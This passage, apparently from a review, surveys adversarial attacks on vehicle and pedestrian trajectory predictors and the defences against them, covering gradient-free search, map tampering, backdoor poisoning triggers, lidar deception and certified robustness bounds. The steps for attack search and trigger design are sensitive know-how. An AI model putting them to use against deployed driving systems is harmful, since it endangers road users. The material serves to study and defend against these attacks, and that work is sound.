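| Dataset | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 1.43 / 5.17 | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.75 / 3.51 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.20 / 2.67 |
| Apolloscape | 1.78 / 3.93 | 1.87 / 3.68 | 1.87 / 2.90 |

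Jiao and colleagues report that their method reduced errors under attack by 32% to 73%, counting sideways and lengthways errors as well as ADE, though ADE on Apolloscape fell by only 26%. Without an attack, the method increased error by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. Mixing attacked and ordinary scenes during training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced the protection.

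Their most useful test used attacks the network had not trained on. Training against sideways attacks alone reduced the network's average error under lengthways attacks from 3.78 to 2.52 metres, while training directly against lengthways attacks reduced it to 1.30 metres. Training against attacks with one goal therefore gives partial protection against attacks with another, and the same may be true of the retrained D-Pool.

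### When the recorded future no longer fits

Even an altered path that a car could drive may give a misleading result if it leaves the driver unable to make the recorded turn. A forecast that the car will go straight would then be correct but have a large average displacement error (ADE), because ADE is measured against the recorded turn.

Schumann and colleagues avoid this by altering the past and future together. Like AdvDO, their attack changes the car's acceleration and curvature, with hard limits on both. It also adds a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d) for an altered position d metres from where it should be. The penalty grows without bound as d approaches 0.9, which keeps the car within 90 centimetres. For the future, d is the distance to the nearest point of the original path, so the car can arrive early or late but must keep to the same manoeuvre.

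They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. It observed 1.2 seconds of driving and forecast the next 1.2. These are the results when the attack aimed to increase ADE:

| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions only | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
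| Controls, past and future | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An average of 53 metres per second squared is more than five times the acceleration of gravity. The short time steps explain much of this. Moving one position by d changes the acceleration there by 2d/Δt², so with steps of 0.1 seconds, a 20-centimetre shift adds 40 metres per second squared. Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the damage reported for earlier attacks probably came from physically impossible inputs, which they note a simple filter could catch.

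Requiring a consistent future cut the error by another three quarters, from 1.03 to 0.25 metres. The attack still doubled the error, and a version that targeted FDE raised ADE to 0.58 metres. But part of the drop occurred because the limits on the future also made the attack change the past less. The largest shift fell from 84 to 15 centimetres on average, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier error was spurious.

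False-collision attacks barely worked in this setting. They raised the rate of predicted collisions from 1.5% to about 2%, whether they altered positions or controls, a far smaller effect than S-ATTack's. Schumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the left-turn scenario.

Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, hiding a real collision. The attacker follows a future path that hits the driverless car, while the altered past keeps the forecast close to the original safe one. About 72% of the altered paths led to a collision that the predictor did not predict, with past positions shifted by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average. The danger is real, but this is weak evidence that the altered past misled the predictor. Because the past changed so little, the attacker may have just changed course after the forecast, which no model could have predicted. They tested no defence against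 any of these attacks.

### Attacking without gradients

Most research on attacking trajectory predictors still assumes access to the model's internals, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). Outsiders usually lack that access to commercial driving systems, but the available evidence suggests that keeping the internals secret offers little protection.

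Zhang and colleagues also ran their attack with particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the model's forecasts. It tries 10 perturbations at a time and moves each towards the best found so far. The damage was very similar to the gradient attack's, though the perturbations were somewhat larger. They explain that the problem is small enough to search directly. On Apolloscape, for example, the six observed positions amount to 12 numbers, while even a small image has thousands.

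An attacker could also build perturbations on one model and use them against another, though less reliably. About 90% of the perturbations Zhang and colleagues transferred this way raised the target model's error. When the target was Trajectron++, however, the resulting errors averaged only about 16% of those on the models used to build the perturbations.

DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses even less information. After each try, the attacker learns only whether the attack has met its goal, such as moving the forecast more than 2 metres to the left on average. The search starts from a randomly altered path that already succeeds and gradually brings it closer to the original:

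1. Take a random step sideways, at about the same distance from the original path, and keep it only if the attack still succeeds.
2. Take a step towards the original path, and shorten the step if the attack stops succeeding.
3. Repeat until no useful step remains or the attacker runs out of tries.

By the paper's measure, the average perturbation in one example fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 metres after 24 tries and to 0.29 metres after about 2,000. In the main experiments, the attacker had 1,000 tries per scene.

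Li and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and Grip++, a graph network, on two driving datasets. They changed the apparent manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, with average perturbations of no more than 0.45 metres, though individual positions may have moved further. The search had no motion limits, but an altered path counted as a success only if it also passed a check against a model of vehicle dynamics.

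The 41% was for the version of Trajectron++ with a map, compared with 78% on the same data for the version without one. A map seems to help, probably because it gives the predictor information that the attacker's driving cannot change. Li and colleagues did not test any purpose-built defences.

When the attacker aimed for a large error, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. These multiples are weak evidence of which predictor is more robust, because the search stops close to the attacker's target error. On Apolloscape, where the target was an ADE of 3.5 metres, the attacked predictors had ADEs of 4.23 and 4.68 metres.

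The yes-or-no answers would also be hard to get on the road. Someone has to compare the forecast with the path the car will really take, and a driverless car does not transmit its forecasts to nearby drivers. An attacker also could not drive through the same scene 1,000 times. DTP-Attack is more plausible for someone who has a copy of the prediction software but cannot inspect it, and prepares the manoeuvre in advance.

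### Altering the map

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, alter the map and leave the observed paths unchanged, assuming that the attacker can tamper with the server that supplies the map. Some predictors read the map as an image, and others as a set of points along the lanes, which the attacker could shift by up to 1 metre. With access to gradients, the attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE on nuScenes from 2.37 to 4.43 metres. Without them, it raised the error to only 2.71 metres, so hiding the model's gradients did help here, perhaps because an image has far more values to search than a path. In a test on 10 scenes, a filter that removes small specks from map images brought errors back to within 5% of normal, while smoothing the lane points helped less. Zheng and colleagues did not test either defence against attacks designed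 to survive it. Most of the pedestrian predictors discussed so far use no map, so they are immune to this attack but lack the protection a map seems to give against altered paths.

### What carries over to pedestrians

Motion limits would probably restrict attacks on pedestrians much less than attacks on cars, because a car cannot move sideways without rolling forwards. On the tightest curve that Schumann and colleagues allow, which has a radius of 5 metres, a car at walking speed would move only about 3 centimetres sideways in the first 0.4 seconds. A pedestrian can step 20 centimetres to the side in that time.

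The slower sampling of pedestrian data has a similar effect. With 0.4 seconds between positions, moving one position by 20 centimetres changes the acceleration by 2.5 metres per second squared. In the social force model, a standing person starts walking with an acceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. A limit at that level would rule out a path that alternates between 20 centimetres left and right, which needs 5 metres per second squared, but would allow many single shifts at S-ATTack's full budget. Moving only the last position by 14 centimetres, enough to cause a collision in the earlier constant velocity example, changes the acceleration by only 0.9 metres per second squared.

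The steep fall in damage that Schumann and colleagues found for cars is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with people. Repeating S-ATTack with speed and acceleration limits taken from recorded walking would show whether damage falls as steeply for pedestrians. The test would also need to replace the bicycle model with one that lets people sidestep, stop and turn on the spot.

Pedestrians' agility also weakens the objection about the recorded future. After a small sidestep, the woman can still do almost anything she could before, so the recorded path remains possible. But it may have become less likely, since a step towards the kerb is some evidence that she means to cross. For pedestrians, the test should be whether people who make such a step usually follow the predicted path. This requires data about real walking, because physical limits alone are not enough to tell.

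The attack would be harder to carry out on foot than by car. Zhang and colleagues imagine software steering the attacking car along the computed path, but few people could time each step correctly and place it to within a few centimetres. An attacker who interferes with the sensors would not have to walk the path.

Gradient-free search should carry over easily to pedestrian models, because eight observed positions are only 16 numbers and the attacker would have more freedom to change them than with a car.

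The defences are less certain to transfer from vehicles to pedestrians. A detector that looks for uneven acceleration already flagged 27% of normal vehicle paths, and would probably raise more false alarms with people, who stop and turn abruptly for ordinary reasons. Smoothing could hide abrupt movements that a driverless car needs to notice quickly, such as a step into the road. Adversarial training looks more promising, since it has helped both vehicle predictors and D-Pool, but it protects less well against attacks not covered in training. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues warn that defences without a guarantee often fail against stronger attacks, so they use randomized smoothing.

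## Attacks through training data and sensors

An attacker can tamper with the recordings a developer trains on, or mislead the sensors that produce the observed paths, instead of editing the positions a finished predictor receives. Research on both kinds of attack deals mostly with vehicles. For pedestrians, the most useful evidence comes from tests with real detectors and trackers, whose ordinary errors make forecasts much worse even without an attack.

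### How a backdoor works in a path predictor

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual way of braking, and a target behaviour, the false forecast that the trigger should produce. They add the trigger to some training examples and replace the recorded futures in those examples with the target behaviour. The share of examples they alter is the poisoning rate. The developer then trains the model as usual, and the attacker later performs the trigger near the car.

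Researchers measure a backdoor attack on an image classifier with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model still labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. A path predictor outputs positions instead of labels, so researchers have had to adapt both measures.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) reports average displacement error (ADE) against the recorded future on ordinary scenes and against the target behaviour on triggered scenes. A low error on triggered scenes means the model has learned the backdoor.

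*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean data. A scene without the trigger counts towards clean accuracy if poisoning raised the prediction error by less than 0.5 metres. A scene with the trigger counts as a successful attack if the error rose by more than 1 metre.

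### Why a neighbour can be the trigger

Training favours any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not it reflects a cause. Suppose that in 5% of the training scenes, a man walks behind a woman, stopping and starting in an odd rhythm, and an attacker has altered those recordings so that she then steps into the road. A network that recognises the rhythm will predict these scenes better. If the network uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across nearby pedestrians, one feature could stay near zero for ordinary walking and rise only for this rhythm. The man's value would then be the largest, and the woman's predicted path would turn towards the road, even though she can't see him.

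Predictors trained on the standard pedestrian benchmarks make little use of neighbours, but this offers little protection, because the poisoned examples would make one neighbour's behaviour very useful for prediction. A predictor that receives no information about neighbours would be immune to this trigger, although the attacker could still hide a trigger in the target's own path.

### Which triggers a driving model learned

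Messaoud and colleagues planted backdoors in AutoBots, using the nuScenes driving data. Trained on clean data, the model had a single-forecast ADE of 3.5 metres. These are the results for three kinds of trigger with a poisoning rate of 30%, where the target behaviour was braking:

| Trigger | ADE on ordinary scenes | ADE from target behaviour, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A car at a fixed distance ahead or behind | 3.9 m | 3.4 m |
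| A car braking at a random position | 5.2 m | 4.1 m |
| A car slowing, speeding up and slowing again | 3.8 m | 2.9 m |

A position alone makes a poor trigger because ordinary cars often occupy the same place. The training data then contains the same pattern with and without the target behaviour, and other drivers can set off the backdoor by accident. Slowing and speeding up, a rarer pattern, worked better. A second car copying another car's movements worked better still, with an error of 2.4 metres from the target behaviour, but the attacker would have to coordinate two cars in traffic.

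Messaoud and colleagues therefore concentrated on combined triggers, such as a car that brakes in a particular place behind the target. The attack worked when they poisoned 5% of the training data, or about 1,600 of 32,186 examples. With the trigger present, the model predicted the attacker's chosen behaviour about as accurately as it normally predicted ordinary scenes. The forecast's average distance from the recorded path rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the chosen behaviour was braking, and to 4.6 metres when it was a right turn. The forecast changed even though the car behind should have had almost no effect on the target.

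### Why error scores miss a backdoor

With the combined triggers at this poisoning rate, the error on ordinary scenes rose slightly, by less than 1 metre. A developer who has only the poisoned data has no clean model to compare with, and so may miss even a rise that such a comparison would make obvious.

The usual test set contains few or no triggers. If a trigger appears in 2 of 1,000 test scenes and adds 3 metres of error each time, the ADE rises by only 6 millimetres. If the attacker has also poisoned the test set, the altered futures are the ground truth for those scenes, so the backdoor improves the score.

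Messaoud and colleagues point out that if a model is scored only on the best of its several forecasts, a backdoor could change the others without affecting the score. A planner that considers every forecast might still react to the changed ones.

### Disguised poison

An altered recording in which a car suddenly leaves the road would look suspicious. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore also bend the road in the poisoned scenes so that the false path appears to follow it. They prepare the poisoned examples on a substitute model, without access to the one they want to attack. These are the results for a 5% poisoning rate, using the most successful substitute for each model. The first two models used nuScenes and the others Argoverse, so errors are comparable only within a row:

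| Model | ADE, clean training | ADE, poisoned training, no trigger | ADE, poisoned training, with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 89% | 77% |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 91% | 74% |
| HiVT | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 95% | 91% |
| TNT | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 92% | 91% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 82% | 80% |
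| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 86% | 89% |

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable. That is reasonable for HiVT, whose error on ordinary scenes rose by only 9 centimetres, but not for MMTransformer, whose error more than doubled. MMTransformer's clean accuracy of 82% does not reflect this because it does not measure how much the error grew in the other 18% of scenes. For the average error to rise by 79 centimetres, the error in those scenes must have grown by more than 2 metres on average.

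The success rate also needs careful interpretation because it counts any large error, whether or not the forecast followed the target behaviour. In one combination, poisoning raised TNT's ADE without the trigger from 0.95 to 2.09 metres. The trigger added only another 0.74 metres, but the reported success rate was 88%, so some of that success must reflect general damage to the model.

The effect of stronger attacks is uncertain because the paper appears to contain an error. One experiment increases the number of cars that perform the trigger, and another increases the poisoning rate. The paper reports the same twelve success rates, to two decimal places, for both experiments beyond their shared starting point, so at least one set is probably wrong. This does not affect the results at 5%.

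### Defences against poisoned data

Checking for forecasts that leave the road caught a backdoor that made the model predict a right turn, but not one that made it predict braking. At a 10% poisoning rate, the right-turn backdoor raised the share of off-road forecasts from 5% to 9%. With the braking backdoor, the share stayed below 5% because the car slows down without leaving its lane.

Messaoud and colleagues also hid three quarters of the neighbours at random during training. At a 10% poisoning rate, this largely prevented the model from learning the backdoor and reduced normal accuracy only slightly. At 30%, the model still learned the backdoor.

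One recommended defence is to group similar future paths and inspect a few from each group by hand. At a 5% poisoning rate, inspecting fewer than 200 examples this way would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned path. But a random selection would need only 90 examples for the same chance, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just below 0.01. Grouping could be more useful at much lower poisoning rates, such as 0.1%, where a random selection would need about 4,600 examples. With either method, the inspector has to recognise the poisoned path as false, which the altered roads are designed to prevent.

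As a defense, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried limiting the influence of unusual examples during training and adding noise to the gradients. The attack's success rate fell only from 91% to 89% against HiVT and from 79% to 74% against MMTransformer.

*State Backdoor* (2026) plants a backdoor in a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. It found that random false actions damaged the model's normal performance, while consistently reversing the correct actions made the backdoor easier to learn. Pedestrian trajectory predictors might behave similarly, but there is little sign of comparable tests on them.

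### From a lidar error to a false forecast

A sensor attack corrupts the sensor's measurements without changing the model or its training data. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a driverless car passing a parked one. Ordinary objects near the parked car disturbed the lidar measurements, so the detector misjudged the parked car's position and the direction it was facing. The predictor then forecast that the parked car would pull out.

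The attack worked mainly through the detection at a single moment. Its effect weakened once that detection was no longer the latest input, which fits pedestrian predictors' heavy dependence on the last position.

In tests on nuScenes, the parked car's predicted path crossed the driverless car's planned path in up to 63% of cases. Lou and colleagues call this percentage a collision rate, but no vehicles collided. Of 400 planned paths, more than half changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

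They also drove a test car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 kilometres per hour. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 metre on average in 18 of 20 trials, while randomly placed objects never did so in 10 trials. The objects and lidar measurements were real, but the researchers computed the plans from recordings of the drives, so the car did not brake in response. The speeds were also low, and the attackers knew the car's software in detail. When the car approached 1 metre to either side of the expected line, only 5 of 10 trials succeeded.

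The defences helped to different degrees. Before any defence, the predicted and planned paths crossed in 40% of cases:

| Defence | Crossing rate |
|---|---|
| Retraining the predictor on attacked inputs | 35% |
| Correcting headings that change faster than a car can turn | 25% |
| Running the detector several times with random parts switched off | 18% |

The last defence worked best but took much more computing time. The heading check suits cars better than pedestrians, who can turn round on the spot.

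Two newer studies also trace the effects of sensor errors on driving. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that makes an object's detected position drift as the viewing angle changes. The tracker registers the drift as movement, and the resulting forecast can make the car brake hard or abandon an overtaking manoeuvre. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles in a test vehicle's lidar data, which caused false emergency braking, but it did not examine path prediction. All three studies concern vehicles.

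### What ordinary tracking errors cost

A deployed predictor receives worse data than most benchmarks provide, even without an attacker. People block one another from view, cameras shake, and trackers confuse people who pass close together. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that most published trackers score below 72% on a standard measure of how well they keep identities consistent, while nearly all forecasting methods assume reliable tracking.

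A single identity switch can distort a forecast more than the small perturbations in most attacks. Suppose a woman and an oncoming man are 1.2 metres apart when they pass, and the tracker swaps their identities at the last observed position. Her path appears to end with a 1.2-metre step to the side. A forecast that repeats this step 12 times ends more than 14 metres to the side.

In *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos*, Yu and Zhou (2021) measured how detection and tracking errors affect predictions for pedestrians in the Stanford Drone Dataset. They trained an LSTM on hand-labelled paths, then gave it the output of a real detector and tracker. The prediction error was 1.18 with hand-labelled inputs. With tracker output, it was that low only for the best-tracked tenth of people, and the tracker correctly followed only 46% of people at all. The paper's formula averages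 squared distances, so 1.18 may not be in metres, but the comparison still holds.

Yu and Zhou improved the tracks by linking detections that led to similar forecasts. This cut identity switches from 3,611 to 1,246 and raised the share of people tracked correctly to 54%. The remaining 46% were still missing or badly tracked, and a better predictor alone could not fix that.

Missed people also dominate the error in some newer evaluations. In *JRDB-Traj*, Saadatnejad, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave Social LSTM detections and tracks from a mobile robot's sensors. Their error measure adds a penalty of up to 5 metres for each missed or invented person. Social LSTM scored 2.65, only 11% better than the 2.98 obtained by assuming that everyone stands still.

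### Newer pedestrian predictors

Accurate recent models are also vulnerable to poor inputs. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested MoFlow on the ETH/UCY scenes as a walking observer might see them. Its best-of-20 ADE was 0.67 metres, compared with about 0.20 metres for clean overhead paths. However, the first-person views were simulated, and the errors in the observed paths were large, averaging between 1.2 and 5.7 metres depending on the scene.

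On real video from a mobile robot, the observed paths were off by 0.66 metres on average, and MoFlow's average displacement error (ADE) was 0.21 metres. The video came from a different place than the ETH/UCY data, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues give no score for clean inputs there, so it is unclear how much the real errors reduced accuracy. But the threefold increase on ETH/UCY is not necessarily typical of every robot.

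Training can recover some of the loss. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, tested three pedestrian predictors on the output of a real tracker. These are the best-of-20 ADEs in metres for a street scene in Oxford:

| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled paths | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
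| Hand-labelled paths, with tracker output smoothed in use | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Paths with simulated tracking errors | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Simulated errors plus guidance from a model trained on clean paths | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The best method reduced the error by 37% to 64% compared with training on hand-labelled paths. The comparison does not include clean test inputs, so it does not measure how much of the error caused by the tracker remained.

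VISTA was also badly overconfident when trained on hand-labelled paths. The regions that should have contained the true position 95% of the time contained it only 26% of the time. The best training method raised this to 86%. A false forecast may be worse for a planner when its stated uncertainty is small.

Errors that drift gradually, as a tracker's often do, made better training examples than independent errors at each position. VISTA's ADE was 0.64 metres with drifting errors and 0.92 metres with independent ones. An error that shifts every observed position equally shifts a straight-line forecast by the same amount, whereas an error in the last position alone is magnified in the forecast.

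Another approach avoids the tracker. *RealTraj* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2024) presents a pedestrian predictor that receives detected positions without identities, so an identity switch cannot affect it. The predictor was more robust than two existing ones to simulated missing detections and position errors. But fake or displaced detections could still mislead it, and Fujii and colleagues did not train it specifically to resist an attacker.

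### Evidence from deployed systems

The researchers in these studies poisoned public datasets, replayed recordings or used their own test vehicles. None of the studies documents a deliberate manipulation of a predictor in public use. The experiments show that the attacks can work under the conditions tested, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried one on a commercial car or robot.

The lack of a documented attack in this research is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary false alarm, in which a car brakes for someone who never steps into the road. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the raw sensor data, the tracker's output and the forecast from that moment. Investigators of the Uber crash could reconstruct how the system had classified and tracked the victim, but outsiders rarely have such records. A backdoor would be even harder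 to find, because the model behaves normally until someone performs the trigger.

Attackers may also have little reason to attempt such an attack when they can stop a cautious driverless car by stepping in front of it. That would make attacks on prediction less likely without making the predictors more robust.

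## Guarantees of robustness and their limits

A failed attack on a predictor shows only that one search didn't find a harmful perturbation. A better search may succeed. AdvDO, for example, worked against vehicle predictors that an older attack had barely affected when both were held to realistic motion limits. Checking every possible perturbation isn't feasible. The observed paths of the woman and her two neighbours contain 48 coordinates, and trying only three values for each would take about 8 × 10²² runs of the predictor.

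An attack gives only a lower limit on a predictor's worst possible error, as Bahari and colleagues point out about their own attack on EqMotion. A guarantee gives an upper limit on the error that any perturbation within a stated size can cause. Researchers have tried to obtain such guarantees for pedestrian predictors by sampling altered inputs to an existing predictor, and by randomized smoothing, which runs a predictor on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs.

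### Two definitions of a robust forecast

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed two formal definitions of robustness in *TrajPAC*. In both, every observed coordinate of every person in the scene may change by up to r, and the forecast must stay within a distance s of a reference path, measured as average displacement error (ADE).

Label robustness uses the path the target really took, Y*. For every permitted input, every forecast Y has to satisfy:

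D(Y, Y*) ≤ s

Pure robustness uses the predictor's own forecasts for the unaltered scene. For every Y, at least one of those original forecasts, Ŷ, has to satisfy:

D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s

Zhang and colleagues set s to 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. Suppose the original forecast for the woman is 0.9 metres from her true path, and a perturbation pushes it 0.2 metres farther from it. The forecast fails the label test because it is 1.1 metres from her true path, but passes the pure test because it has moved only 0.2 metres. If a perturbation instead moves the forecast from 0.4 metres left of her true path to 0.4 metres right of it, the forecast passes the label test but fails the pure test, because it has moved 0.8 metres.

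Label robustness combines accuracy with stability, and researchers can check it only on recordings, where the true future is known. Pure robustness can be checked without knowing the true future, but a predictor that always makes the same bad forecast would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues applied both tests only to the closest of 20 forecasts, so the tests did not limit where the other 19 could fall.

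### A linear stand-in for the predictor

TrajPAC treats the predictor as a black box and works in three steps:

1. Draw random perturbations uniformly from the permitted range, run the predictor on each and record the error.
2. Fit a linear function of the observed coordinates to these errors. The fit minimises λ, the largest gap between the function and any recorded error.
3. Find the function's highest value within the permitted range, add λ, and compare the total with s.

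The third step is easy because a linear function is highest when every coordinate moves as far as it can in the direction that raises it. Suppose the function gives an error of 0.5 metres for the unaltered scene, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 8. If r is 3 centimetres, the highest value is 0.5 + 8 × 0.03 = 0.74 metres. Adding a λ of 0.15 metres gives 0.89 metres, which is below the 1-metre threshold, so TrajPAC rates the predictor robust for that scene. If the total is above the threshold, TrajPAC checks the samples and the function's highest point for a real violation, and returns "no" if it finds one and "unknown" if it doesn't.

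The number of samples, K, depends on how much certainty the researcher wants. For T observed steps and N neighbours, it has to satisfy:

K ≥ (2/ε) · [ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1]

Zhang and colleagues set both ε and η to 0.01, which makes K about 10,700 samples for the woman and her two neighbours, and about 84,000 for 26 people, roughly the average at UNIV. To save time, they made a rough fit first, then refitted only the most influential coefficients on 12,000 new samples. Their formula allows up to 54 coefficients for that many samples. For MID, a slow diffusion model, they used 3,000 new samples, enough for only nine coefficients.

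The method takes its name from "probably approximately correct", which refers to these two settings. "Approximately" means that up to 1% of random perturbations (ε) may produce an error outside the margin λ. "Probably" means that there is up to a 1% chance (η) of drawing samples so unrepresentative that this limit does not hold.

An attacker does not choose perturbations at random. Suppose an attack works only when three particular coordinates are each in the top tenth of their range. That region is 0.1% of the permitted range, so the predictor could fail everywhere in it and still pass. If the error rises steadily towards that region, the linear function will reflect the rise, but it can miss a sudden jump. TrajPAC's guarantee is therefore good against random errors of the kind it sampled but much weaker against an attacker. Bahari and colleagues similarly object that the result depends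 on the distribution of the sampled noise.

### TrajPAC's results

Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on the same 15 people, three from each ETH/UCY scene, with a radius of 3 centimetres. The middle column gives the average best-of-20 ADE without a perturbation. The other columns count how often TrajPAC returned yes, no and unknown:

| Predictor | Label robust (yes / no / unknown) | ADE, unaltered | Purely robust (yes / no / unknown) |
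|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 8 / 4 / 3 | 0.43 m | 8 / 1 / 6 |
| MemoNet | 11 / 2 / 2 | 0.40 m | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| AgentFormer | 1 / 13 / 1 | 0.39 m | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| MID | 5 / 8 / 2 | 0.30 m | 13 / 1 / 1 |

MID was the most accurate on the unaltered scenes but failed the label test for 8 of the 15 people. AgentFormer was about as accurate as MemoNet but passed once, while MemoNet passed 11 times. These differences are large, but 15 people are too few for a firm ranking, and some results depend on where the threshold is set. For one person at ZARA1, MemoNet passed with an upper limit of 0.98 metres, while Trajectron++ failed with 1.01. When the radius grew to 10 centimetres, the order reversed, as MemoNet's limit rose to 1.49 metres and Trajectron++'s to 1.12.

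To check TrajPAC's results, Zhang and colleagues also attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD found no violation in any case that TrajPAC had rated robust, which they take as evidence that TrajPAC is sound in practice. But PGD found only 6 of the 17 label violations that TrajPAC had already found for these two predictors, so its failure to find any in the cases rated robust is weak evidence that none exist.

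Some of those 17 violations may be due more to chance than to the perturbation. All four predictors sample their forecasts randomly, so among tens of thousands of samples, some sets of 20 would have been poor even for the unaltered scene. Running the predictor equally often without a perturbation would show how many violations occur by chance.

The linear function's coefficients also show which observed positions matter most. For one person at ZARA2, Zhang and colleagues found that more recent positions had more influence and that the target's own path was often the most influential. This agrees with the noise tests on the last observed position. Among the neighbours, MemoNet was most sensitive to two people walking straight towards the target, and Trajectron++ to two people walking away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit Trajectron++'s sensitivity because defenders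 would probably watch the people approaching. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single scene.

The TrajPAC paper describes its method as highly efficient, with a running time of seconds, but that time covers the fitting and the check, not the sampling. At the reported speeds, collecting the samples for one person would take about 13 minutes with Trajectron++ and 14 hours with MID.

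### Guaranteed bounds from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee that holds for every perturbation within a stated size. Bahari and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observed coordinate of the target's path. They run the predictor on 100 noisy copies of the path and take the median of each forecast coordinate.

The guarantee comes from a property of the noise. If an attacker shifts the observed path, the noisy copies are centred on the shifted path instead of the original one, but the two sets of copies overlap. Suppose some outcome has probability p for the original path. After a perturbation of total size R, its probability is still at least:

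Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result holds for any predictor because it depends only on how much the inputs overlap.

By definition, half of the forecasts lie below the median. Applying the formula with p = 0.5 shows that the median after an attack has to lie between two percentiles of the original forecasts:

q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ median after the attack ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

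Here q(0.3) is the value below which 30% of the forecasts lie. If R is 0.1 metres and σ is 0.2 metres, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose the 100 forecasts for the woman's final sideways position have a 31st percentile of −0.4 metres, a median of 0.1 and a 69th percentile of 0.5. Then no perturbation of total size 0.1 metres can move the smoothed forecast outside the range from −0.4 to 0.5 metres. The ranges for her two coordinates form a box around each forecast position.

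R, the total size of the shifts, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Bahari and colleagues set R to 10 centimetres for a path of nine positions, so an attacker could move every position by about 3.3 centimetres or a single position by 10 centimetres.

More noise brings the two percentiles closer together. They are the 11th and 89th at σ = 0.08, the lowest setting Bahari and colleagues used, and the 40th and 60th at σ = 0.4, the highest. But noise of 40 centimetres is nearly as large as a normal step between observed positions, so the predictor has less usable information and its accuracy falls.

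Bahari and colleagues also tried the mean instead of the median, which gave much wider bounds. They think outliers are the likely reason. The formula for the mean suggests another. It needs a lowest and highest possible forecast, l and u, which they take from the extremes in the training data, clipping any forecast outside them. If m is the position of the mean within that range, from 0 to 1, the lower bound is:

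l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − R/σ)

If the range is −10 to 10 metres, the mean is zero, and R and σ are the same as before, the mean's bounds are −3.8 and 3.8 metres, even if all 100 forecasts are within a few centimetres of one another. The median's bounds depend on how far the forecasts spread.

### Cleaning the noisy paths

To recover some of the lost accuracy, Bahari and colleagues clean each noisy path before it reaches the predictor, using a small diffusion network trained to remove noise from walking paths. The network reduced noise of 24 centimetres to 14, while a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method, reduced it to 16.

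The denoiser improved the guarantee more. Bahari and colleagues measure the box at the last forecast step by half its diagonal, which the denoiser reduced from 1.20 to 0.78 metres when the predictor's FDE was 1.2 metres. In a separate simulation without smoothing, the denoiser also lowered the collision rate of a robot moving through a crowd with noisy inputs, from 21.0% to 15.1%, close to the 13.1% without noise.

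### Certified error and certified collisions

Certified FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the box. It limits how wrong the smoothed forecast can be at the last step under any permitted perturbation. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which at least one neighbour is inside the box at some step. These are the results for one forecast per person on TrajNet++, with distances in metres:

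| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBots | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

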